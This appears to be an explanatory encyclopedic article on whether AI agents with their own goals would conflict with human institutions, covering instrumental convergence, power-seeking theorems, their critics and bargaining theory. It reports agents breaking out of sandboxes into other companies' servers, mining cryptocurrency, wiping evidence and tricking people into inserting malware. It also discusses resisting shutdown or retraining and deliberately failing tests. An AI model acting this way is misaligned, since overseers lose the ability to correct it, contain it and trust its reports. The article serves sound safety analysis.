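# Conflict between AI systems with independent goals and human institutions

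## What does it mean for an AI system to have goals of its own?

Conflict between AI systems and human institutions is a subject of research and dispute in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The worry is that AI systems would pursue objectives nobody gave them, and so compete with people for computing power, money and control, or attack the digital systems on which companies and governments run. Machine revolt is an old theme in fiction, as in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". Researchers are mostly concerned instead with a system that harms people as a by-product of pursuing some other end. Since 2026 they have had real cases to debate. According to a summary by Bloch (2026), a lawyer at the Australian firm Allens, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two models under test had broken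 out of their test environment and then into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them pass the test.

Whether such an episode involves a goal of the system's own depends on the definition. Strictly speaking, an independent goal is one that an AI system acts on and that neither its developer nor its user gave it or would approve. Much of the dispute over "rogue AI" is between people who mean different things when they say that such goals do or don't exist.

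### Agents, training and goals

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. An AI agent is a model that someone has set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other programs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as doing this with little or no human oversight. Unlike earlier models, agents can act directly on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, centres its advice on managing agents on this difference. For example, a chatbot that is wrong about how to clean up a database gives bad advice, but an agent with the password can act on the same mistake and delete the data.

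Developers therefore often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits, for instance, an agent's internet access or the files it can change. This works only if someone sets up the sandbox. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and run the model outside its developer's control. The *Singapore Consensus* puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones.

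An AI agent acquires its goals through training, rather than from a programmer writing them in line by line. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers have to test the resulting model to discover what dispositions it has acquired.

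Training an AI system to maximise a score can give it a goal its developer did not intend in two ways. In goal misspecification, the score is a poor measure of what the developer wanted. For example, a coding model that is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of checks can also earn the reward by tampering with the checks. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right, but the system learns a goal that fits the training data and fails on new data. For example, an agent trained in mazes where the prize was always in the top right corner may learn to head for that corner, and it will then go there even when the prize is elsewhere.

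Either failure can produce misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. Misalignment differs from loss of control because operators may still be able to halt a misaligned system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes this distinction. It also separates capabilities, such as the ability to operate without help, from propensities, which determine whether a system would use those capabilities to undermine human control. Claims about an agent's goals are claims about its propensities, so proof that an agent can break into a bank's computers does not show that it would.

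An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. For example, a commuter wants the train to come only as a way to get to work, and stops caring about it once a neighbour offers a lift. The thesis of instrumental convergence depends on this distinction. It states that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals such as survival and acquiring resources.

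*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, by having it move through a small grid towards a goal square, one step at a time. In one layout, a locked door blocked the way, so the model first had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. Even on a small grid with every square in view, the moves alone do not show whether the model had a goal of collecting keys or was distracted by an object that usually matters in such puzzles.

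### Three cases under one phrase

In the mildest case, an agent pursues the task a person assigned but uses means that the person forbade or would have forbidden. *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience* (Trent, 2026) compares this to a satellite navigation system told only to reach the airport as fast as possible. The system may plot a route through a park, though a human driver would know without being told that playgrounds are off limits. Some of the 2026 incidents look like this. Scientific American reported that agents in a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took unsanctioned actions on the open internet while trying to complete a cybersecurity challenge. In such a case, people assigned the final goal, and only the instrumental goals, such as getting into a server or obtaining a password, are independent.

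Training can also give an agent an objective that was rewarded but that nobody intended, such as getting a passing score. The agent then pursues the assigned task only as far as it leads to the score. A stolen answer sheet serves this agent as well as a solution would, though it would be no use to an agent that pursued a correct solution. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify. It can be described as an assigned task, "pass this test", carried out by forbidden means, or as the result of a habit of score-seeking learned in training, and Bloch's summary fits both descriptions. The difference matters in practice because clearer instructions may stop an agent from using forbidden means, but they may do little against an objective in the model's parameters, which every copy of the model carries into every task.

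In the most demanding case, an agent has a lasting aim that it keeps from task to task and pursues even when its developer, its users or anyone else opposes it. The classic arguments about AI takeover concern this kind of agent, but there is less evidence for it than for the other cases. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes most current systems as reactive, meaning that they respond to prompts and maintain no stable goals across interactions. Over long runs, agents are still prone to drifting from their goals, getting distracted and accumulating errors. The ability to work on a single task for a long time is little evidence of a lasting aim, because such an aim must persist after the task ends.

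Different arguments about conflict depend on different assumptions about an AI system's goals. The claim that AI agents will break into computers and do damage requires only that agents use forbidden means. The claim that this will recur across products, and that better instructions will not stop it, requires an unintended objective from training. Predictions that AI systems will gather resources for years, hide their intentions until they are strong, or spread copies of themselves to survive attempts to stop them require a lasting aim. Treating an AI system as a standing party to a war or a treaty also requires a lasting aim, because an agent whose preferences change from week to week can neither keep a bargain nor plan to betray it.

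Both those who warn about AI systems with their own goals and those who doubt the danger confuse pursuing an assigned task with having lasting aims. If an agent breaks into a computer system to raise its test score, that is weak evidence that AI systems have long-term plans. But an agent can still do harm while only doing its job. A hospital that loses its records is harmed even if the agent that deleted them was following instructions. The distinction may also become less clear as people give agents longer and vaguer tasks. An agent told to increase a company's profits indefinitely would have an assigned goal that works, in many respects, like a lasting aim.

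### What a claim about goals commits one to

On a behavioural reading, an AI system has a goal if the goal predicts what the system does, whether or not the system feels desire or is conscious. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a formal version of this idea by MacDermott and colleagues. Let *D* be a decision, and let *U* be a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves a candidate goal. *D* is goal-directed with respect to *U* to the extent that the hypothesis "*D* is optimising *U*" predicts the probabilities of the various choices in each situation. In the standard example of a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese, the score is lowest if the mouse turns left and right at random and highest if it always makes the uniquely best move towards the cheese.

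To say that a system has a goal is to predict how it will behave in cases nobody has tried yet. If a mouse in a maze is after the cheese, it should change course when someone moves the cheese and look for a detour when someone blocks a corridor. If an agent has the goal of keeping administrators out of a server, it should try another method when someone closes off the first. For a lasting goal, the prediction also has to hold across unrelated tasks and under different operators, which takes far more evidence to show than a single alarming episode.

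Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of this amounts to objective measurement. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. Even when there is cheese, it is unclear whether the mouse is after this cheese, any cheese or food in general. The same problem affects the 2026 break-ins. The goals "pass this test", "get high scores" and "finish whatever the user asks" may all predict the same intrusion, and differ only in what they predict the agent will do next. Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each animal's best move now depends on its guess about the other, which depends on the other's guess in turn, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An agent facing a security team is in the same situation. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

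That is a good reason to distrust anyone who names an agent's one true goal, but goals can still help with prediction. A chess player, for example, does well to assume that the opposing program is trying to win. A more practical difficulty is that behaviour can mislead in both directions. As Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill, and an agent with misaligned goals may behave well for as long as doing so serves those goals. They therefore also examined the model's internal activations, from which they recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. The model's actions broadly agreed with both. A real network is unlikely to be as easy to read as a small grid, but this kind of evidence could in principle show whether an agent is pursuing a goal or only happens to act as if it were.

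Other sceptics object to the vocabulary. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that AI can neither think for itself nor act independently, and that talk of rogue agents lets companies avoid responsibility. He writes that OpenAI's agents entered Australian and US government databases after failing at their assigned tasks, apparently with no restrictions to prevent it. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who said the agents in a case at the AI company Anthropic were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, observes that many powerful systems do not raise fears of going rogue. Tesla's cars have not decided to ignore traffic laws for purposes of their own, and nobody worries that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, will start thinking about other biological structures.

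Newport is right that a capable system does not necessarily have goals. But his examples are systems built for one job, and an agent with a command line, an internet connection and a loosely worded task can surprise its owner in far more ways. Higgins's point about responsibility holds however one describes the software, since a company is responsible for what results from a gap it leaves open. His denial that AI can act independently is less convincing. He himself says the agents behaved in ways that OpenAI did not predict, and that is enough for a conflict over means, whether or not AI systems have minds. Häggström's *Going rogue* treats the Hugging Face incident as the clearest warning so far because of the agency and raw intelligence involved, neither of which requires malice.

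### What the conflict would be about

The institutions at stake include cloud providers, which rent out computing power, software repositories, which store code that other programs use, and credential systems, which control access through passwords and digital keys. They also include payment networks, public services such as health insurance databases, and power grids. According to Bengio and colleagues, how much harm an agent could do depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels it can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure may be able to create new computing resources or copy out a model's parameters, while a customer-service chatbot without that access could not.

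An agent can come into conflict with these institutions by competing for their resources, attacking them, or resisting their attempts to correct it. An agent that competes takes some of an institution's resources but leaves it working. The clearest example so far is weakly sourced. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) relays a report by a team with ties to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and apparently used the team's servers to mine cryptocurrency, though it had not been prompted to do either. An attack damages or subverts the institution itself. During the British tests, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, models tried to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project, which could have spread it to anyone who used the code.

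Resistance to correction means preventing people from noticing, changing or stopping what an agent does. Fortune reported that agents in those same tests wiped evidence of their activities. Resistance is the most serious of the three for institutions, because they ordinarily deal with the other two by correcting the offender. A cloud provider can bill a customer who uses too much or close the account, and a court can order an attacker to stop, but these remedies work only if someone can find the offender and enforce them.

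*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classifies possible incidents by what the AI system does, leaving aside why, and distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration from inside. Breaking in means entering a system without permission, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, and Sourbut estimates that it costs trillions of dollars a year. He considers the problem largely manageable because defenders keep finding and patching the weak points. Breaking out means leaving the environment meant to confine the agent. The Hugging Face incident involved both breaking in and breaking out.

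Full escape would mean that an AI system runs where its makers cannot shut it down. In an infiltration, a system would work against an organisation from inside it. Sourbut calls both hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". An agent that has only broken out of its sandbox usually still runs on its developer's machines, so the developer can end the run once somebody notices. After a full escape, the developer could no longer do this, and stopping the agent would be up to whoever owned the computers it had reached.

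## Why would AI agents with different goals all seek resources and control?

An agent that designs bridges and an agent that trades shares have different goals, but each will usually get more done if it keeps running and has plenty of computing power. The thesis of instrumental convergence generalises this observation to agents with many different goals. It is the main reason to expect AI agents to come into conflict with people even when their goals have nothing to do with people.

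*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that AI systems with different goals will tend to seek resources and control, using the example of a robot designed only to play chess. If the robot is capable enough, Omohundro argued, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

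The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out two relevant theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This would make advanced AI partly predictable, even though its final goals could vary so widely. Bostrom expects the prediction to work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would help them.

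### What almost any goal seems to require

Self-preservation is the simplest case. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) sums it up by noting that a chess player who is turned off plays no chess. The same applies to an agent that must keep a website online for a year. If its operators shut it down in March, it can't fix an outage in April, so it has a reason to keep running whether or not it fears death. This puts it in conflict with whoever controls the off switch, which may be the operator, a cloud provider or a court. The reason to keep running is weaker for an agent whose task will be over in ten seconds. Bostrom adds that software can copy itself, so an agent may care little whether a particular copy survives as long as something with the same goal carries on.

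An agent also has a reason to keep its final goal. If developers retrained a paperclip-making agent to dislike paperclips, there would be fewer paperclips, which is bad by the agent's current standard. Developers correct their models by retraining them, so the agent's reason to keep its goal puts it in conflict with them. But an agent sometimes has a reason to change its final goals. Bostrom points out that it might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, because others would then be willing to make deals with it.

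*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that rational agents need not protect their goals. Abandoning a goal is not a failure to do what the goal requires, since the agent no longer has it. But an agent deciding today whether to let someone retrain it tomorrow still ranks the possible futures by the goal it has today. The objection therefore works better against the idea that changing one's goals is irrational than against the prediction that a far-sighted agent would try to prevent the change.

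Resources are useful for most goals too. Omohundro lists space, time, energy and matter, and for today's AI agents the list would include computing power, money and passwords. Even an agent with a modest goal may still have reason to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will keep checking if it gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them. This affects people because they already own most of what such an agent could use.

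The fourth item is capability, meaning better reasoning, more information and better technology. Omohundro says in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a system which improves its own algorithms will do better at everything it does afterwards. He adds that if its designers block access to its code, it will look for a way around the barrier, for instance by building a second program to do what it cannot do itself. That would put it in conflict with the people responsible for security. Bostrom is more cautious. He says an agent with reliable advisers may have little use for intelligence of its own, and he mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock.

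Self-preservation and goal-keeping both concern people's power to override an agent. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats this power as a reduction in what the agent can expect to achieve. Suppose an agent would achieve 100 units of its goal if left alone, but there is a 20% chance that people will intervene and reduce this to zero. Its expected achievement is 80 units, and cutting the chance of intervention to 5% would raise that to 95. The agent could do this without hurting anyone, by behaving well, making itself indispensable, or influencing the few people who can override it. Clark concludes that a goal of promoting human welfare would rule out killing people but not managing the agent's overseers. This reasoning assumes that the agent sees no value in correction. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be, and regards human intervention as evidence about it, may prefer to leave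 people's power to intervene intact.

### From convergence to catastrophe

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* suggested that these theses give the outline of an argument for expecting catastrophe by default. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2021 report, broke the argument into premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents it, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

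1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and able to pursue goals as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
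6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of six probabilities. If each were 80%, the product would be about 26%. Instrumental convergence supports the premise that misaligned systems will seek power. It also supports the premise that alignment is hard, because it is difficult to find a useful goal that power would not serve. Even if the last two premises were false, AI agents could still have smaller conflicts with people, such as fights over servers or bank accounts.

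### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent gets there. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today.

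In this model, power is the average value an agent could achieve from a state, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an agent starting in state *s* would collect by acting optimally, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front converts a sum over all future steps into something like an average per step. A state has high power if an agent starting there can usually do well, whatever its goal.

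Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of four states. If it accepts shutdown, it ends in state A. If it avoids shutdown, it can choose among B, C and D. We don't know what the agent values, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for 75% of the draws, even though none of them gives survival any value of its own.

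If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only A will get 1/2 on average, so the power of its position is 1/2. An agent that can pick the best of B, C and D has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. If a running agent could reach 99 end states and an agent that accepts shutdown could reach only one, avoiding shutdown would be optimal for 99% of draws of the rewards.

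Turner and colleagues' theorems work without an even spread by taking any assignment of rewards and considering all the ways to shuffle it among the states. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to distribute them, and the 4 lands on the shutdown state in only 6. In general, suppose one action opens up a region containing a relabelled copy of everything a second action opens up, and no other action leads to either region. Then at least as many shufflings favour the first action as favour the second. Since designers often model shutdown as a state with no way out, "most" reward functions in this sense favour avoiding it.

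### What the theorems do not show about trained systems

The theorems describe optimal policies for reward functions chosen without regard to what anyone wants. Developers do not choose rewards that way, and no training process is guaranteed to produce an optimal policy. A model also may not adopt the reward as its goal, as happened with the agent that learned to head for the corner of the maze. So even if three quarters of all conceivable reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, the share of trained agents that would avoid it could be different.

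Later work has loosened the assumptions without removing this gap. According to Clark, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 from optimal agents to the much wider class of decision-makers that can be redirected to different objectives by changing their parameters. The extended result still describes tendencies across the space of possible objectives, and does not establish what any particular agent will do. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued that an agent that has learned a goal consistent with its training would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They derived this conclusion rather than testing it experimentally, and they assumed that training had produced a goal. Clark accepts that it is an open question whether the most advanced trained models internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

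Thorstad thinks counting states is a suspect method. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. In the four-state example, splitting A into nine Dreamland states would make entering it optimal for nine draws in twelve, or 75%. Either developers can make AI agents safe by offering them Dreamland, which nobody believes, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike. In the second case, we can infer little about what the agent will choose from the number of states.

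The best reply is that a running agent has more options than one that has been shut down, however one labels the states. A running agent can write code, send messages or do nothing, while a stopped one can only do nothing. This supports the direction of the effect but not the 75% figure, which assumes that the end states are distinct and that the agent's preferences about them are independent. The mathematics doesn't determine how many such states the real world contains.

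Thorstad also questions why shuffled rewards should matter to an agent with unshuffled ones. He values helping an old lady across the street and is horrified by the idea of robbing her. Swapping the values he assigns to these acts on paper does not show that he could easily have grown up with the swapped values, and adding ten more crimes he could commit against her would not make that more likely. Whether an AI agent could easily have had dangerous values depends on how it learned the ones it has. This objection is strong against inferring behaviour from a count of possible goals, but weaker where there is reason to expect training to go wrong in a particular direction, such as a scoring procedure that rewards a coding agent for tampering with the checks.

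### Being useful and being pursued

Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that power would help an agent to the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Thorstad distinguishes these claims by noting that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world. Carlsmith's conclusion requires an even stronger claim than Bostrom's, that agents will pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently.

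For the same reason, Thorstad argues that misalignment alone would not be enough. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that their loss hardly mattered to it. He doubts that capable language models will be like this, since they understand human morality well. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

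That test shows that a model can recognise an outrageous plan when asked to judge it. An agent in the middle of a task isn't asked, and the models that broke into Hugging Face's servers could presumably have explained why breaking in is wrong. But Thorstad's main point still holds. Breaking into a server to pass a test is far less extreme than disempowering humanity, and proponents need a separate argument that agents which do the first would also do the second. His objection weakens the case for catastrophe far more than it weakens the expectation that AI agents will sometimes take things they should not.

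Gallow makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him, but he does not try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He then asks what decision theory predicts about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we know nothing about her desires and treat them as randomly drawn from all possible desires.

In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia's desires are as likely to favour the first as the second, because every desire that favours one outcome has a mirror image that favours the other. Gallow finds three biases in more complicated choices. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In many cases she is also more likely to preserve her desires than to change them, and more likely to take paths that offer further choices later. The last bias arises for the same reason as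 in the four-state example, which is that a single option is unlikely to be better than the best of several.

These biases make some choices more likely without guaranteeing them, and they do not amount to a desire for survival or resources. Gallow illustrates this with Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but lets her choose again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to pull the trigger, because more of her possible plans begin that way. This result depends on Gallow's assumption that Sia can care about every detail of her history, including how many times she plays. An agent that cares only about whether a report gets written would gain nothing from a second round and would take the safe option.

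This suggests a reply to Gallow. Developers train agents to produce results that take time and resources, not to have random desires about entire histories. For such agents, the usefulness of staying on does not depend on the odds that a randomly chosen desire would favor it. Clark replies in this way, starting from a goal that takes time to achieve and deriving directly from it what the agent would lose if interrupted. Clark acknowledges that this reply has limits. It shows that an incentive exists but not how large it is, which is not enough to predict what agents will do. It also makes substantive assumptions about what agents value, which Gallow says the argument needs.

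Another reply is that low odds are enough. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, writes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true of a real 50% risk, but a probability based on knowing nothing about an agent's desires will rise or fall as soon as someone learns how developers trained it.

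### When does the thesis predict anything?

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He describes an agent's situation by the lotteries available to it, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the situation with more power, since the extra lotteries may help and cannot hurt. If the set of lotteries grows in every direction, as it might when an agent gets more money or computing power, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the larger set, even at a small risk of a bad outcome.

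Survival fits this definition. A destroyed agent faces only one lottery, over what happens in the world without it. A surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can choose others too. But the definition rarely settles real choices, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. For example, taking a job in another city brings in more money but rules out dinner with one's old friends.

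When options involve such trade-offs, knowing that an agent seeks power may not be enough to predict what it will choose. Tarsney proves this with an example in which an agent has two ways to influence which of four outcomes occurs. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will choose the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that only wants one particular outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. Both agents seek power, but they want different kinds of it, and nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

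The thesis is strong again when absolute power is within reach, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent of the kind Tarsney considers would rank absolute power at least as high as anything else, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other things an agent values. Bostrom and his critics therefore disagree partly about what kind of world advanced AI will enter. Bostrom's most dramatic claims, such as the colonisation of the universe for raw materials, concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He says that competition with equals would complicate matters in ways that nobody yet understands well.

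### Are intelligent agents single-minded?

All these arguments treat an agent as something that maximises a utility function. Heylighen (2026) rejects this assumption in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that animals have no master goal. Evolution gave them many separate responses, such as thirst, fear and disgust at bitter food, which check one another and direct attention to what matters at the moment. In his view, language models have picked up a similar mixture of values from human writing. A model that plans a paperclip factory chooses each step because it seems plausible in context, so it would not propose feeding people into the machinery.

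Heylighen adds that a single-minded optimiser could not be very intelligent. The number of possible sequences of events grows exponentially with each step, and an agent without a sense of relevance could not tell which ones to consider. To remove every obstacle to paperclip production, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, computer viruses and meteorites, find a remedy for each, and work out how the remedies interfere with one another. AI researchers call this the frame problem, and no amount of computing power can solve it by brute force.

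Omohundro gives a possible answer in his talk. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel and making no progress by their own standards. Competitors can exploit inconsistencies like this, so an agent able to rewrite itself would want to remove them, until it behaved like a maximiser of a single utility function. But Bostrom observes that an agent that does not expect to meet such exploiters has little to gain from making its beliefs consistent. Tarsney is also sceptical of arguments that competition must turn every advanced agent into a maximiser.

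A better answer is that convergence does not require a single-minded agent. An agent that needs a password only has to notice that it lacks one, not list every possible obstacle. A learned sense of relevance makes useful steps like getting the password easier to find. Human writing has many examples of people saving money, keeping spare copies, getting round rules and covering up mistakes, and a model that selects plausible steps can draw on them. Heylighen also accepts that pressure to maximise one measure leads AI systems to exploit loopholes, and developers apply this pressure whenever they use reinforcement learning with an imperfect score.

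His objection is strongest against the idea of an agent that pursues one aim for years at any cost. An agent with many competing values may drop a plan that starts to conflict with one of them, as people do. This weakens the assumption that agents will have lasting aims, but it gives little reason to expect that an agent won't use forbidden means to finish its current task.

### From wanting resources to taking them

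An agent can have a reason to acquire something but a stronger reason not to attack its owner. The four-state example ignores this because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce the agent's reward there. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and resisting shutdown carries a penalty of 0.25, the share of draws in which resistance is optimal falls from 75% to about 50%. With a penalty of 0.5, it falls to about 27%. The agent still has more options if it stays on, but in most draws they don't make up for the larger penalty.

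The risk of failure can also discourage conflict. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI system's choice depends on how much it expects to gain from conflict compared with cooperation. A system that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it is less dangerous, because an attack is less likely to succeed and the system has less reason to launch one. If an agent could either buy 60 units of computing power or attempt a theft that would yield 100 units if it succeeded and none if it failed, theft would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 60%. Trade can therefore make peace attractive even to an agent that does not care about people.

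Having power does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and would each give way to any of the others, so each has complete power over the order. When parties want different things and will not give way, one side's power does at least partly reduce the other's. Even then, an agent may want power, but not enough to destroy its rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but do not wipe out every competitor, perhaps because they value the welfare of people elsewhere at least modestly.

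Effort, risk and the prospect of trade deter an AI agent from open conflict much more than from petty intrusions, unless somebody is likely to notice the intrusions and respond. An agent considering war with a government faces a high chance of defeat and would lose whatever it could have gained by cooperating. An agent that deletes a log entry, or tries a password it has come across, may lose almost nothing if the attempt fails.

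## Would AI agents and people fight or strike a deal?

Conflicting goals can explain why an AI system and people have a dispute, but not why they would fight rather than settle it. Two companies that both claim a warehouse can spend a tenth of its value on lawyers, or they can settle and share that money. Similarly, a fight over computing power between an AI system and the people who own the machines would damage data centres and interrupt work that both sides care about.

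Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that an explanation of war has to show what stopped the two sides from agreeing on the same outcome without fighting, since both would have been better off. This is true even when one side, or both, could gain more than they lost by going to war. For rational parties, he found two convincing explanations. Either the sides know different things and have reasons to mislead each other, or they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

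### The range of possible deals

Fearon's model treats war as a lottery with an expensive ticket. Suppose an AI system and a group of people both want a pool of computing power, and count the whole pool as 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The AI wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the AI *a* and people *b*, measured as shares of the pool. The AI can then expect *p* − *a* from a fight, and people can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. If *x* is the AI's share in a deal, both sides prefer the deal to fighting whenever

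*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

Suppose the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning the whole pool, and its losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the pool and people's would equal 0.15. The AI then expects 0.5 from fighting and people expect 0.25, so both do better with any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.75. These deals make up the bargaining range. The range is as wide as the two sides' losses added together, so some deal exists as long as fighting would cause any loss. Where the range falls depends on power, not fairness. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.9, it would accept no less than 0.8.

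The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide what they are fighting over. They could easily split computing power, but not the master password to a data centre. Fearon doubts that indivisibility matters much, since a side that gives way can accept something else in return, or the sides can draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a deal both sides prefer to fighting exists even when the prize is indivisible. However, a lottery only works if the loser accepts the result instead of fighting.

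### When both sides expect to win

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while people put it at 0.3. The AI wants at least 0.6 of the pool. People expect 0.55 from fighting, so they will offer the AI at most 0.45, and no split satisfies both sides. The range disappears whenever the AI's estimate of its own chance exceeds people's estimate by more than the combined cost of fighting. Here the gap is 0.4 and the combined cost is 0.25.

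Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds of winning, so a lasting disagreement means that at least one side knows something it cannot or will not share. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders underrated Japan's army. Japan could not correct them by saying its forces were good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI agent that knew of an unpatched flaw in a data centre's software would face the same problem, because demonstrating the flaw would prove the agent's strength but also let engineers fix it.

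An AI system might also have a reason to look weak, because a developer may shut down a system that looks dangerous. States, by contrast, can often get better terms by exaggerating their strength. To avoid being shut down, a system could do badly on tests on purpose. People would then underestimate it and offer too little, with no way of knowing how far off their offer was.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for human labour across much of the economy. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

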